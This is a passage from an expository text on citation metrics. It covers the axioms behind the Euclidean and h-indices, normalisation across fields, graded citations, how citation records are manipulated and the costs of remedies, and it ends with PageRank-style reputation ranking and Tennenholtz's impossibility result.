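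Consistency, totality and Archimedeanness also lead to sums when ranking departments. If hiring a member without papers doesn't affect a department's standing, departments rank by their total score. If cloning every member doesn't affect it, they rank by their average score per member. Marchant compares a department of 50 people with 2,000 citations to one of 5 people with 250. A learned society that wants to reward merit might prefer the small department, which has 50 citations per member compared with 40 in the large one. A doctoral student might choose the large one because it offers more opportunities.

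### The Euclidean index

Total citations satisfy independence but give no extra credit for an outstanding paper. In *How To Count Citations If You Must* (2016), Perry and Reny looked for an index that does both. They allow citation counts that are not whole numbers, and require an index to be continuous, so that tiny changes in the counts cannot make it jump. They then impose five properties:

- *Monotonicity*: adding a paper with enough citations does not lower the index. This is weaker than the monotonicity in the rest of the literature, because a poorly cited paper may still lower it.
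- *Independence*: adding the same paper to two records does not change which ranks higher.
- *Depth relevance*: it is not the case that splitting a paper in two, and dividing its citations between the halves, always leaves the index at least as high.
- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every citation count in two records by the same factor does not change which ranks higher.
- *Directional consistency*: suppose two records tie, and still tie after a year in which their most cited papers gain equally many citations, their second papers gain equally many, and so on. If the papers keep gaining citations at those rates, the records tie in every later year.

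The only index with all five properties, apart from others that rank authors in the same order, is √(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²), the square root of the sum of squared citation counts. Perry and Reny call it the Euclidean index because the same formula gives the length of a line from its coordinates. None of the five properties compares the index's value with a number of citations, as Woeginger's axioms for the h-index do.

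Perry and Reny show that the first four properties, together with continuity, imply that an extra citation to any paper raises the index. Independence then makes the index a sum of values, one for each paper, as in Marchant's theorem.

Scale invariance requires the value of a paper with x citations to be x raised to some positive exponent. If a paper with 10 citations is worth k times as much as one with 5, a paper with 20 must be worth k times as much as one with 10. Doubling a paper's citations therefore always multiplies its value by the same number. The same holds for any other factor, and only powers behave this way.

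Depth relevance requires an exponent above 1. Suppose a database records a paper with 100 citations as two papers with 50 each. The total value stays at 100 if the exponent is 1, rises from 10 to 14.1 if it is one half, and falls from 10,000 to 5,000 if it is 2.

Directional consistency then requires the exponent to be 2. A sum of cubes, for example, violates it. Suppose one author has papers with 6, 0 and 0 citations and another has papers with 5, 4 and 3, so they tie at 216. If each author's papers gain 4, 2 and 1 citations a year, the records after one year are 10, 2, 1 and 9, 6, 4, which tie at 1,009. After two years they are 14, 4, 2 and 13, 8, 5, and the second author leads 2,834 to 2,816.

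If an index sums the squares of citation counts and the two authors' records tie at the start and after one year, they tie in every year. A paper with x citations that gains d a year contributes x² + 2txd + t²d² after t years. The t²d² terms have the same sum for both authors. The tie at the start makes the sums of x² equal, and the tie after one year then makes the sums of xd equal, so the totals are equal for every t.

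The theorem needs all five properties. If we drop any one, a different index satisfies the other four:

| Property dropped | An index that satisfies the rest |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | 1 divided by the number of papers |
| Independence | citations of the most cited paper |
| Depth relevance | total citations |
| Scale invariance | sum of x² + x |
| Directional consistency | sum of x³ |

The case for directional consistency is that if two records tie, and still tie after a year of the same growth, further years of that growth should not separate them, since nothing distinguishes those years from the first. But the property applies only when two different records happen to tie twice, and few committees will have a view on that case. Anyone who finds the property unpersuasive must choose among all exponents above 1, and the choice matters. To match ten papers with 100 citations each, a single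 paper needs 464 citations if the exponent is 1.5, 316 if it is 2, and 215 if it is 3.

Some comparisons don't depend on the exponent. Author P, with citation counts (10, 8, 5, 4, 1), has a Euclidean index of 14.4, and author Q, with (25, 3, 3, 2, 1), has an index of 25.5. Q's running total is higher than P's at every point, and Perry and Reny note that every index in the family must then rank Q higher.

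### Rescaling the macroeconomists

Scale invariance matters because fields differ in how much they cite. Perry and Reny rely on a 2008 study in which Filippo Radicchi and colleagues examined papers published in 1999. Papers with 100 citations were about 50 times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering. Dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field made the fields' citation distributions nearly identical.

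Suppose a department prefers one macroeconomist to another because of a higher h-index, and then a specialist in industrial organisation also applies. To compare all three, the committee divides the macroeconomists' citations by a constant. This can reverse the h-index ranking of the two macroeconomists, just as doubling all citations removed P's lead over Q.

Perry and Reny used Glenn Ellison's data on the top 50 American economics departments to test how often rescaling citations changes h-index comparisons within a field. Papers by the 88 macroeconomists who worked in no other field averaged 97.9 citations, and those by the 64 comparable specialists in industrial organisation averaged 55.2. Dividing the macroeconomists' citations by 1.77, the ratio of the two averages, changed how 95 per cent of them compared on the h-index with at least one other macroeconomist, counting ties that appeared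 or disappeared. For 60 per cent, at least one comparison strictly reversed.

These percentages count people with at least one change, so they make the disruption look larger than it is. For the macroeconomist who ranked 47th, 13 of 87 comparisons changed, and 8 of those were reversals. Most changes occurred between people with similar h-indices. Perry and Reny reply that departments tend to choose between candidates of similar standing, so these are the comparisons that matter.

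Another method is to leave the citations unchanged and divide each h-index by the field's average h-index. In Perry and Reny's example, two mathematicians have h-indices of 2 and 8, and two biologists have 7 and 27. The table shows the results of applying this method to h and to h + √h, which ranks the four people in the same order as h before the division.

| | h | h divided by field average | h + √h | h + √h divided by field average |
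|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician 1 | 2 | 0.40 | 3.4 | 0.48 |
| Mathematician 2 | 8 | 1.60 | 10.8 | 1.52 |
| Biologist 1 | 7 | 0.41 | 9.6 | 0.46 |
| Biologist 2 | 27 | 1.59 | 32.2 | 1.54 |

With h, the first biologist ranks above the first mathematician, and the second mathematician ranks above the second biologist. Both comparisons reverse with h + √h, so the result depends on which of the two equivalent indices the committee started from.

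A second test compared each index's ranking of economists with a national ranking of the departments that employ them. An index gained a point for each pair of economists it ordered the same way as their departments, and lost a point for each pair it ordered the opposite way. The total divided by the number of pairs was 0.185 for the Euclidean index and 0.161 for the h-index. The best exponent between 1 and 4 was 1.85, which scored almost the same as 2, the exponent in the Euclidean index.

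This is weak support. Without ties, these scores would mean the two indices agree with the department ranking on about 59% and 58% of pairs. Ties count as zero, which lowers the h-index's score because the h-index takes only whole values. The department ranking also dates from 1995, while the staff lists date from 2011.

### One famous paper

Under the Euclidean index, an author with a single paper of 317 citations ranks above one with ten papers of 100 citations each. An author needs four times as many equally cited papers to double the index, but only twice as many citations per paper. A citation also counts for more if it goes to a paper that is already highly cited. If an author's two papers have 10 and 1 citations, the sum of squares is 101. Another citation raises it to 122 if it goes to the first paper, and to 104 if it goes to the second.

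Andersen (2017), in *An empirical and theoretical critique of the Euclidean Index*, objects that squaring citation counts exaggerates a bias already present in them. Researchers often cite well-known papers out of habit, so these papers attract citations partly because they are famous, a pattern known as the Matthew effect. Andersen agrees that an index should not favour spreading citations as thinly as possible, but denies that it should therefore favour concentrating them.

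He also tested whether the index adds any information, using 255,755 authors who began publishing between 2000 and 2005. The index had a correlation of 0.99 with total citations. He then took 7,122 authors with more than 50 papers and repeatedly drew random samples from each author's papers to see how much the scores varied. The Euclidean index was no more stable than total citations.

The first result is less damaging than it sounds, because almost any two measures of impact will be correlated across a population that runs from obscure scientists to famous ones. Among the 10,000 authors with the highest Euclidean indices, the rank correlation with total citations was 0.85, and there was no correlation with the h-index. So squaring citation counts does make a difference among the top authors, where the highest-stakes decisions are made. But Andersen's result shows that the case for the index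 rests on depth relevance, since total citations satisfy the other four properties and are easier to understand.

According to Perry and Reny, an author with twice the Euclidean index of another is as good as someone with the other's papers and twice as many citations on each. Andersen agrees to some extent but urges great care with such statements. What counts as "good" depends on the purpose of the assessment, and authors with the same score can have very different records.

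*Citation indices and dimensional homogeneity* (2017) raises a further problem with units. If we measure citations in citing papers, the h-index is in papers and the Euclidean index is in papers to the power of 1.5, so the two can grow at different rates over a career. If an author publishes one paper a year and each paper gains one citation a year, the h-index rises from 5 after ten years to 10 after twenty, while the Euclidean index rises from 19.6 to 53.6. The Euclidean index therefore gives senior authors a larger proportional lead, though this does not affect comparisons between people at the same career stage.

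Economists have adopted the index, though in a diluted form. Users of RePEc, a volunteer-run database that ranks economists, voted to approve it in May 2017 (RePEc, 2017). The score first adjusts citations for the typical number of references in the paper's field. RePEc now computes 36 rankings of each economist, drops the two best and two worst, and combines the rest with a harmonic mean, an average that gives good ranks the most weight.

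That last step can break the properties that the axioms guarantee. RePEc gives an example in which one economist ranks above another worldwide but below the other within their region, because ranks depend on who else is on the list. Departments were also hard to score, because RePEc divides an economist with several employers between them, and one cannot simply split a sum of squares. Its experimental solution weights each member's squared score by their share of employment in the department, adds up the results, and takes the square root. If all members are full-time and have no papers in common, this equals the Euclidean index of their pooled papers.

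### Rivals that give up independence

The largest-rectangle index, which Levene and colleagues call the χ-index, is also scale invariant. *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* justifies it by analogy with John Nash's theory of bargaining. Two people who bargain can each measure their own gains, but they have no common unit for comparing them. Nash's solution picks the deal that maximises the product of the gains, because that deal stays the same when either person's unit changes. An index can likewise maximise the product of papers and citations, instead of treating one paper as worth one citation, as the h-index does.

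In computer simulations that added random noise to steady careers, the new index produced fewer ties than the h-index without more accidental reversals between stronger and weaker researchers. It also grows roughly in proportion to the length of a steady career, as Hirsch wanted. But it breaks independence. For example, one paper with 10 citations ranks above three papers with 3 each, by areas of 10 to 9, but adding a paper with 3 citations to both records reverses the ranking, with areas of 10 and 12. The index can also reward a very long list of barely cited papers, so its designers recommend excluding rectangles with extreme proportions.

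*Scholarly Influence* (Chambers and Miller, 2013) starts from pairs of authors that dominance cannot rank. For example, Alice has two papers with 6 citations each, and Bob has three with 3 each. The best record that both dominate is Carol's, with two papers of 3 citations each. The worst record that dominates both is David's, with papers of 6, 6 and 3. Chambers and Miller require the lower-ranked of Alice and Bob to tie with Carol, and the higher-ranked to tie with David. Their reason is that Carol's record is only just bad enough to be dominated by both Alice's and Bob's, and David's is only just good enough to dominate both.

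These two conditions lead to step-based indices. They include all the threshold indices that Deineko and Woeginger characterised, such as the h-index and Google Scholar's i10-index (the number of papers with at least 10 citations), and others, such as the citation count of an author's most cited paper. Chambers and Miller propose a mixture that follows the h-index up to 10 and the i10-index after that, because few junior scholars have papers with 10 citations.

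The i10-index also satisfies independence, so the two approaches overlap. But the h-index gives David and Bob the same score, which is hard to accept because two of David's papers have twice as many citations as Bob's.

Chambers and Miller also describe a "renaming paradox". If an author changes a paper's title, a database may count it as two papers and divide its citations between them. Only indices that depend solely on total citations are unaffected. If an author's only paper has 100 citations and the database splits them evenly, the author's Euclidean index falls from 100 to 70.7. Depth relevance therefore makes an index sensitive to clerical errors.

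### Can citation counts compare fields?

To divide by a field's average, we need to know what the fields are. Macé imagines an economic theorist and a graph theorist with identical citation counts. The graph theorist's record seems more impressive if we compare mathematics with economics, where papers receive more citations, but the economic theorist's seems more impressive if we compare economic theory with graph theory, where papers receive more. The comparison therefore depends on how finely we divide the fields, and many papers belong to several. Even among the economists in Ellison's data, fewer than half worked in a single field. RePEc (2026) was still asking its users to vote on how to determine authors' fields.

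Normalisation also hides influence between fields, because it sets their averages to the same level. In 2010, less than 3 per cent of the citations in economics journals went to political science, while more than 10 per cent of the citations in political science journals went to economics.

Macé therefore uses a weaker condition, *field comparability*, which requires two fields to have equal average scores only when they never cite each other. No index computed from citation counts alone can meet even this condition if it gives cited authors scores above zero and uncited authors zero.

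A small example shows why. Two separate fields each have two senior authors who cite each other and two uncited junior papers that cite the seniors. Two juniors wrote one paper each in the first field, and one junior wrote both in the second. The seniors' combined scores are S in the first field and T in the second, so equal averages require S/4 = T/3. If instead one junior wrote both papers in the first field and two juniors wrote one each in the second, the seniors' citation counts and therefore their scores stay the same, but equal averages require S/3 = T/4. Both equations hold only if S and T are zero.

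The problem comes from the assumption that it does not matter who wrote the citing papers. Macé (2017), in *The Limits of Citation Counts*, drops this assumption and proposes an index of "intellectual debt". Each author owes one unit of credit, divides it equally among their own papers, and divides each paper's share equally among its references. An author's score is the credit they receive. If someone has written two papers, one with 10 references and one with 50, each citation from the first is worth 1/20 and each from the second 1/100. In a closed field, the total credit equals the number of authors, so the average score is 1. The index can be computed without deciding where one field ends and another begins.

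The fractional citation count divides each citation only by the number of references in the citing paper. This prevents a paper with 50 references from having as much influence as ten papers with 5 each. But the total credit in a field then equals its number of papers, so fields whose authors publish more have higher averages per author. For journals, *The Measurement of Intellectual Influence* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2004) had already made it an axiom that long reference lists should not change a ranking.

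Intellectual debt oddly gives a citation from someone who has written one paper twenty times the weight of a citation from someone who has written twenty, if the papers have equally long reference lists. A beginner also owes as much in total as a veteran. Macé suggests weighting authors by the number of years in which they have published, but this restores comparability only between fields with similar mixes of careers.

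### Citations with grades

All these indices count each citation as one unit of credit, although a scholar may cite a paper to build on it, mention it in passing or refute it. Marchant concedes that a record should include the "sign" of each citation, but he regards its absence as a flaw in the data, not in independence. If two authors add papers with the same number of citations, but one paper's citations are mostly critical, the papers are not the same.

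Scite now labels citations as supporting, contrasting or mentioning, and Semantic Scholar marks some as highly influential. An index can first combine the labels on each paper's citations into a score for the paper, and then combine the papers' scores into a score for the author. Marchant's theorem covers the second step, because its proof works for any list of paper types. A paper's type could be "12 supporting, 3 contrasting, 40 mentioning", and independence would still lead to a sum of values.

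In the first stage, someone has to decide whether a contrasting citation should raise or lower the score. If it lowers the score, the index violates the ordinary form of monotonicity, because an extra citation can reduce the total. A field where people openly dispute one another's results would also score lower than one where they ignore weak work.

A Euclidean index squares each paper's score, which turns negative scores into positive contributions. Suppose paper A has 5 supporting, 25 contrasting and 20 mentioning citations, and paper B has 15, 1 and 14. A has more citations, 50 to 30. If supporting citations count +1, contrasting ones −1 and mentions 0, B leads by 14 to −20. But squaring gives A 400 and B 196, so A leads again, and each further contrasting citation would raise its author's index. A Euclidean index of graded citations therefore has to set negative scores to zero before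 squaring.

"Influential" labels don't cause this problem, because they only add weight. They could also answer part of Andersen's objection, since habitual citations of famous papers would count for less in an index that gave little weight to passing mentions.

Automatic labels have to be very accurate before they improve a score, especially for rare grades. Suppose that 20 of an author's 1,000 citations are truly contrasting. A program that recognises 90 per cent of these, and wrongly marks 5 per cent of the others as contrasting, will report 18 real cases and 49 false ones, so nearly three quarters of its "contrasting" labels are wrong. Its overall accuracy is 95 per cent, which is lower than the 98 per cent a program would achieve by never using the label.

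If we know the error rates, we can correct the total by subtracting the 5 per cent false alarm rate from the observed 6.7 per cent and dividing by 0.85, the difference between the two detection rates. This gives the true 2 per cent. But false alarms vary by chance, so the corrected figure for this author would be 20 with a standard error of about 8. With 100 citations, the standard error would exceed the true number.

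The error rates may also differ between fields. If scholars in one field write "we fail to replicate" and those in another only hint at disagreement, a program will detect more contrasting citations in the first. Labels would then need normalising by field, which again requires drawing boundaries between fields.

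## How citation records are manipulated

Strategy-proof rules stop raters from gaining by misreporting, but they don't stop scholars from altering their citation profiles before an index is computed. Scholars can cite their own work, edit the online profiles that list it, trade citations with colleagues, or buy them. A monotonic index never lowers a score because of an extra citation, so a planted one can't hurt the author unless somebody notices it.

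### Self-citations

Suppose an author, R, has nine papers with 40, 22, 12, 9, 7, 6, 6, 5 and 3 citations. Seven of them have at least 6 citations, but only five have at least 7, so R's h-index is 6. To raise it to 8, R needs eight papers with at least 8 citations. Four papers already qualify, and the next four are short by 1, 2, 2 and 3 citations, so eight self-citations are enough. R can add them by writing three new papers, since each can cite every earlier paper once.

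| R's record | Total citations | h-index | Euclidean index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 110 | 6 | 49.6 |
| Eight self-citations to papers just below the threshold | 118 | 8 | 50.7 |
| Eight self-citations to the most cited paper | 118 | 6 | 56.3 |

The eight citations, if aimed at the h-index threshold, raise the h-index by a third, the total citation count by 7 per cent and the Euclidean index (the square root of the sum of squared citation counts) by 2 per cent. The Euclidean index rises most when all eight go to the most-cited paper, because squaring gives more weight to citations of highly cited papers. Doing this takes eight new papers instead of three, but it is harder to spot, because researchers often have honest reasons to cite their best-known work.

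Incentives seem to affect how often people cite themselves. *On the Vulnerability of Citation Metrics* (Smarsly, 2026), a literature review, reports that Italian professors of civil engineering notably increased their self-citation rate after Italy introduced an accreditation system based on citations.

### Merging and splitting papers

Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, displays total citations and the h-index on authors' profiles. Profile owners can merge the preprint and journal version of a paper so that they count as one, but the site lets them merge any two papers. *The H-index can be easily manipulated* (de Keijzer and Apt, 2013) studies what authors can gain from this if a merged entry receives the sum of the citations. An author with 20 papers cited at least 21 times each could raise their h-index from 20 to 21 by merging two other papers with 11 citations each.

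They prove that a quick procedure determines whether any merging can raise an author's h-index. It leaves papers with more than h citations alone. It merges each of the top h papers that has exactly h citations with one of the author's least cited papers, which lifts it above h. It then merges all the remaining papers into one, and the h-index rises if the merged paper has more than h citations. For R, merging the sixth paper with the one that has 3 citations gives a paper with 9, and merging the remaining two, with 6 and 5, gives one with 11. R now has seven papers with at least 7 citations.

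Finding the highest h-index that merging can achieve is much harder. The author must group weakly cited papers so that each group reaches the threshold without wasting citations. De Keijzer and Apt prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

van Bevern, Komusiewicz and colleagues (2014), in *H-Index Manipulation by Merging Articles*, considered two stricter ways to count. The union rule counts a paper that cites both versions only once, and Google Scholar used this rule when they checked. The fusion rule also treats the author's own merged papers as single papers when they cite others, and ignores citations between versions of the same paper. The researchers also modelled authors who merge only papers with similar titles, to avoid suspicion. In the table, "hard" means NP-hard.

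| How a merged paper's citations count | Raising h by one when any papers can merge | Finding the best h when each paper has few similar ones |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | easy | easy |
| Union | hard | easy |
| Fusion | hard | hard |

Computational hardness is weak protection against manipulation, because it concerns the worst case and most publication lists are short. The researchers' programs solved most realistic cases for the sum and union rules within seconds. They tested the profiles of 35 artificial intelligence researchers, 22 of them chosen because they were early in their careers. When any papers could be merged, three merges raised everyone's h-index by at least one. For half of the 22, two merges raised it by about as much as 19 months of normal growth. But when merged papers had to share at least 60 per cent of their title words, three quarters of those tested could gain nothing.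 A large gain therefore requires merging papers with very different titles, which a suspicious reader can see.

Authors can also undo legitimate merges. Deliberate splitting is harder to prove than deliberate merging, because the author can claim to have been too busy to tidy the profile. *h-Index Manipulation by Undoing Merges* (van Bevern et al., 2016) shows that finding the best way to extract papers from merged entries is computationally easy under the sum and union rules. A quarter of the 22 early-career authors could raise their h-index by at least two, and some outliers could raise it by five. These figures are less certain than those for merging, because a program created the merged entries by joining papers with similar titles.

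R's record shows how the three indices respond. The table uses the sum rule.

| R's record | Total citations | h-index | Euclidean index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 110 | 6 | 49.6 |
| Two merges (6 with 3, and 6 with 5) | 110 | 7 | 50.6 |
| Two most cited papers merged | 110 | 6 | 65.0 |
| Two most cited papers each split in half | 110 | 7 | 37.7 |

Under the sum rule, merging or splitting papers leaves total citations unchanged, but either can raise the h-index. The Euclidean index always rises when cited papers merge, because (x + y)² is greater than x² + y², so a manipulator needs no algorithm to raise it. If R merged all nine papers, the index would reach 110. Depth relevance discourages splitting, but it also makes this index the most vulnerable of the three to merging.

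The union rule counts a paper that cites both the preprint and the journal version only once, so an author can score higher by keeping the versions separate when many papers cite both. If the preprint has 20 citations, the journal version has 30, and 15 papers cite both, the merged entry has 35. Keeping the versions separate adds 15 to the author's total. It also raises the Euclidean index, because 20² + 30² = 1,300 is greater than 35² = 1,225.

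### Citation mills

Citation mills are businesses that sell citations. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers*, studied them using 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles, and also surveyed staff at ten top-ranked universities. Most respondents considered citations when judging candidates, and more than 60 per cent of those took the numbers mainly from Google Scholar. Only 574 of the 30,000 people contacted replied, so the exact shares are uncertain.

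*Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), a preprint, compares five authors who had suspicious profiles with authors who had similar careers. Of the suspicious authors' citations in their peak year, 96 per cent were missing from Scopus, a database that vets the journals it covers, compared with 43 per cent for the others. Ten papers citing one suspicious author all cited the same 45 of that author's papers. The researchers also examined 50 papers citing the five authors and found that 18 referred to the suspicious author only in the bibliography. Because the researchers chose these five for their odd profiles, the comparison shows what manipulation can look like but not how common it is.

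They then invented a scientist and had ChatGPT write 20 papers on fake news under that name, citing only the scientist's own work. Google Scholar credited the scientist with 380 citations and an h-index of 19. Twenty papers that all cite one another would have 19 citations each, which gives exactly these numbers, but some of the citations in the experiment went to papers that did not exist. One preprint server deleted the papers after two weeks, but the citations stayed on Google Scholar. The researchers also bought 50 citations for the scientist from a company, which delivered them in five papers. These papers repeatedly cited other authors, who may have been customers too.

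In *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026) collected 2,988 papers uploaded by five accounts that they suspected of selling citations on ResearchGate, a social network for scientists. After reading a sample, they thought language models had written many of the papers, but they did not measure this. They found 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists. One author received 224 of their 436 citations from papers in these groups, and another received 22 of 27.

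For comparison, a network of almost 35,000 physics papers contained 309 such groups, most of them very small. Both figures are probably too high. The physics data omit citations to papers outside the network, and the researchers could collect only about a quarter of the references and citations on ResearchGate, so some lists may look identical only because they are incomplete. The shares of individual authors' citations are better evidence of manipulation than the number of groups.

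Smarsly tested how machine-assisted papers affect an established author's citation metrics. A colleague drafted two papers with ChatGPT, revised them, and published them on a website with 50 and 75 references to Smarsly's work. When Google Scholar indexed them, Smarsly's total citations rose from 2,555 to 2,615 and later from 2,629 to 2,715. The i10-index, the number of papers with at least ten citations, rose from 69 to 71, but the h-index stayed at 27. Each new paper can add only one citation to an earlier paper, so two papers can raise the h-index only if enough earlier papers are within two citations of the next threshold. The test covers only one author, but the result fits the arithmetic of R's record, in which scattered citations mostly raise the total and raising the h-index requires citations to particular papers.

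Paper mills, which sell whole manuscripts, also supply citations. 许 (2026), in *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大*, reports that the statistician Adrian Barnett and colleagues ran a text classifier on 33,159 papers from 20 high-impact cancer journals. It flagged 12.3 per cent of them as resembling retracted paper-mill papers. Flagged papers received up to twice as many citations as the others, and often cited one another. In one journal, they may have inflated the average number of citations per paper over two years by 10 to 21 per cent.

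The classifier also flags some genuine papers, but Barnett does not expect this to change the overall pattern. Random errors would only make the gap look smaller. The result would be less reliable if the classifier tended to flag genuine papers on fashionable topics, which attract many citations anyway. However, Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) reports that the suspect papers also had unusually few readers for their citation counts, a pattern that popular genuine papers should not show.

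More paper mills may be turning to selling citations because customers can now use language models to write their papers instead of paying someone. *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, from the scholarly publishers' association ALPSP, describes mills that offer packages of up to 50 guaranteed citations.

### Citation rings

Researchers can also produce citations without paying anyone, by forming a citation ring whose members agree to cite one another. If five members each publish three papers a year, and every paper cites one chosen paper by each of the other four, each chosen paper gains 12 citations a year without any self-citation.

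Frequent mutual citation does not prove an agreement to trade citations, since specialists in a small field also cite one another often. *Trust-Aware Citation Cartel Ranking in Scholarly Knowledge Graphs* (2026) therefore adds information about what each citation is for. The researchers trained a program on 205,897 citations that a language model had labelled, then used it to classify about two million more. A group whose members mostly cite one another in passing looks more suspicious than one whose members reuse one another's methods.

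### What the remedies cost honest authors

A database can exclude self-citations, which would cancel R's gain from the eight new ones. This would also take credit from a researcher who has spent ten years developing one method and has to cite the earlier steps. Authors in small fields would lose the most because few others work on their topics. Excluding citations from former co-authors as well would catch some rings, but it would penalise members of large collaborations. Neither rule affects a mill, because its papers carry other people's names.

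Limiting how many citations an author can receive from one paper works better against mills. Ibrahim and colleagues found a scientist who received 45 citations from each of 45 papers. A limit of three per paper would cut the total from 2,025 to 135. Most honest authors would lose little. Even among 1,016 authors whose citations had jumped suddenly, about 95 per cent of citing papers cited the author three times or fewer. Pioneers would lose more, because others cite many of their papers together. The people who run the database would also have to choose which of an author's papers get the credit. A mill could still get around the limit by spreading the citations over fifteen times as many papers, which language models make easy to write.

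Macé's index of intellectual debt instead limits the total credit each citing author can give. An invented scientist with 20 papers would have only one unit to give across all of them, but a mill could still invent more scientists.

Other remedies look for unusual citation records. Ibrahim and colleagues propose the c²-index, the largest n for which n papers each cite a scientist at least n times. Some Nobel laureates score above 40 on this index, so the researchers multiply it by the share of the scientist's citations that come from those n papers. After this adjustment, no laureate scores above 2, while four scientists from public scandals all score above 5. In a database of more than 200 million papers, 485 scientists have an adjusted score of at least 5, but we can't tell from four known cases how many of them are innocent.

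*Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals* (2026) describes several existing indicators of concentrated citations, including total citations divided by the square of the h-index. This ratio cannot fall below 1, and a low value means that almost every citation counts toward the h-index. R's ratio falls from 3.1 to 1.8 after the eight self-citations aimed at the threshold, and the invented scientist's ratio is 1.05. But an honest beginner with four papers of 4 citations each has a ratio of exactly 1, so a low ratio is not sufficient evidence of manipulation by itself.

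Even strong evidence that citations are fake does not show who arranged them. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes preprints that paraphrased real papers, were published under the names of nonexistent authors, and disproportionately cited a few researchers. One of these researchers' papers had 91 citations, all but four from preprint servers. The two researchers who benefited most denied any involvement and asked the server to remove the fakes. One of the people who uncovered the network pointed out that someone could use the same method to discredit a colleague. A database that automatically punished the beneficiary would make such attacks worthwhile.

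Delisting removes people or journals from a database or ranking. Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science database, publishes an annual list of highly cited researchers. It reports that in 2021 it excluded about 300 candidates, or 4.5 per cent, after checking their records. The number rose to about 2,000 in 2024 and 2,400 in 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Hyperprolific authors’ omitted from highly cited researcher list*. These exclusions depend partly on human judgement, which suits ambiguous cases better than a fixed threshold but is hard to apply to millions of profiles.

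Delisting can also harm people whom nobody suspects. When Clarivate removes a journal from its rankings for inflating its own citations, honest authors who published there lose a credential. In 2025 Clarivate also discarded highly cited papers by people it had excluded from its list of highly cited researchers the year before. Co-authors of those papers lose credit too, although Clarivate (2025) presents the change as an improvement in how it filters papers. According to Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers*, Clarivate dropped all of mathematics from the list for two years because the field has relatively few papers and one topic had come to dominate it in a way that suggested manipulation.

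By 2013, Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas had used false papers to inflate Google Scholar's citation counts, in *The Google Scholar Experiment*. Twelve years later, Richardson (2025), in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, found no sign that Google Scholar had acted. Inaction spares honest authors from false accusations, but they still have to compete with colleagues who buy citations.

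## Weighting raters by their own reputation

Most citation indices weight all citations equally, so citations from five citation-mill papers help an author as much as citations from five papers by the leading researchers in the field. A natural fix is to give more weight to endorsements from people with good reputations. This requires a reputation graph instead of a list of grades. It also seems circular, because a member's score depends on the scores of her backers, which depend on the scores of their own backers, who may include her.

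We can resolve this circularity by treating the scores as a set of simultaneous equations, with one equation and one unknown score per member. To solve them, we give everyone the same score, recompute each member's score from the scores of their backers, and repeat until nothing changes. Mathematicians call the resulting list of scores an eigenvector, which means that multiplying it by the table of weights gives the same list, up to a common factor.

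The best-known system of this kind is PageRank, which Google's founders and two colleagues devised in the late 1990s to rank web pages by the links between them. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to, and every page also gets a small fixed amount. With the usual settings, the formula is:

score of v = 0.15 + 0.85 × (sum, over v's backers, of each backer's score divided by the number of members that backer supports)

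The 0.85 is called the damping factor.

### PageRank on four members

Suppose that a backs b, b backs c, c backs a, and d also backs a. Each member backs only one other, so nobody's score needs dividing. Nobody backs d, so d scores 0.15. The other equations are a = 0.15 + 0.85(c + d), b = 0.15 + 0.85a and c = 0.15 + 0.85b. Substituting the last two into the first gives a = 0.513 + 0.614a, so a = 1.33. Repeated recomputation gets there more slowly:

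| Round | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.72 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.11 | 1.61 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1.65 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 0.15 |
| Final | 1.33 | 1.28 | 1.24 | 0.15 |

The scores also describe a random walk by a web surfer who follows a random link from the current page 85 per cent of the time and otherwise jumps to a page chosen at random. In the long run she spends 33 per cent of her time at a, 32 at b, 31 at c and 4 at d, which are the final scores divided by four.

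Without the jumps, she would leave d and never return. She would circle through a, b and c forever, spending equal time at each, so a would tie with b and c despite having an extra backer.

The damping factor also determines how much a backer's standing matters. *Axiomatic Foundations for Ranking Systems* (Altman and Tennenholtz, 2008) gives an example with six members. Members 1 and 2 back 3, 3 backs 4 and 5, 4 backs 5, 5 backs 6, and 6 backs 4. Member 3 has two backers whom nobody backs, while member 6 has one backer, who has the highest score. With a damping factor of 0.8, member 6 scores 1.61 and member 3 only 0.52. With a factor of 0.3, member 3 is ahead by 1.12 to 1.07. Lowering the damping factor therefore makes PageRank behave more like a count of backers.

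### Three postulates that clash

Tennenholtz asked what any ranking of the members of a reputation graph should satisfy, whatever formula lies behind it. He proposed three postulates:

- *Generality*: the rule ranks the members of every reputation graph.
- *Transitivity*: a member with more important backers ranks higher. X's backers are more important than Y's if we can pair each of Y's backers with a different backer of X who ranks at least as high, and either some pair is unequal or X has a backer left over.
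- *Weak monotonicity*: if X ranks above Y although X's backers are not more important in this sense, then at least one of X's backers must rank above at least one of Y's.

Transitivity does not determine whether a member with two minor backers should rank above a member with one important backer. Weak monotonicity rules that out, but it allows the two to tie or the member with the important backer to rank higher.

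Tennenholtz proved that no rule satisfies all three postulates. The four-member graph is enough to show this. Transitivity puts d last, because d is the only member without a backer, and it restricts the other three as follows.

1. *a must rank above c.* Suppose instead that c ranks at least as high as a. Then a's backer c is at least as good as b's only backer, a, and a has d left over, so a ranks above b. It follows that b's backer, a, outranks c's backer, b, so b ranks above c. But then a ranks above c after all.
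2. *b cannot rank above a.* If it did, c's backer would outrank b's, so c would rank above b and therefore above a, which step 1 rules out.
3. *If a ranks above b, then b ranks above c*, because b has the better backer. The order is a, b, c, d.
4. *If a and b tie*, both still rank above c, by step 1. The order is a and b level, then c, then d.

Both orders violate weak monotonicity. If the order is a, b, c, d, then a ranks above b although both of a's backers, c and d, rank below b's backer, a. If a and b tie, then b ranks above c although b's backer, a, ties with c's backer, b.

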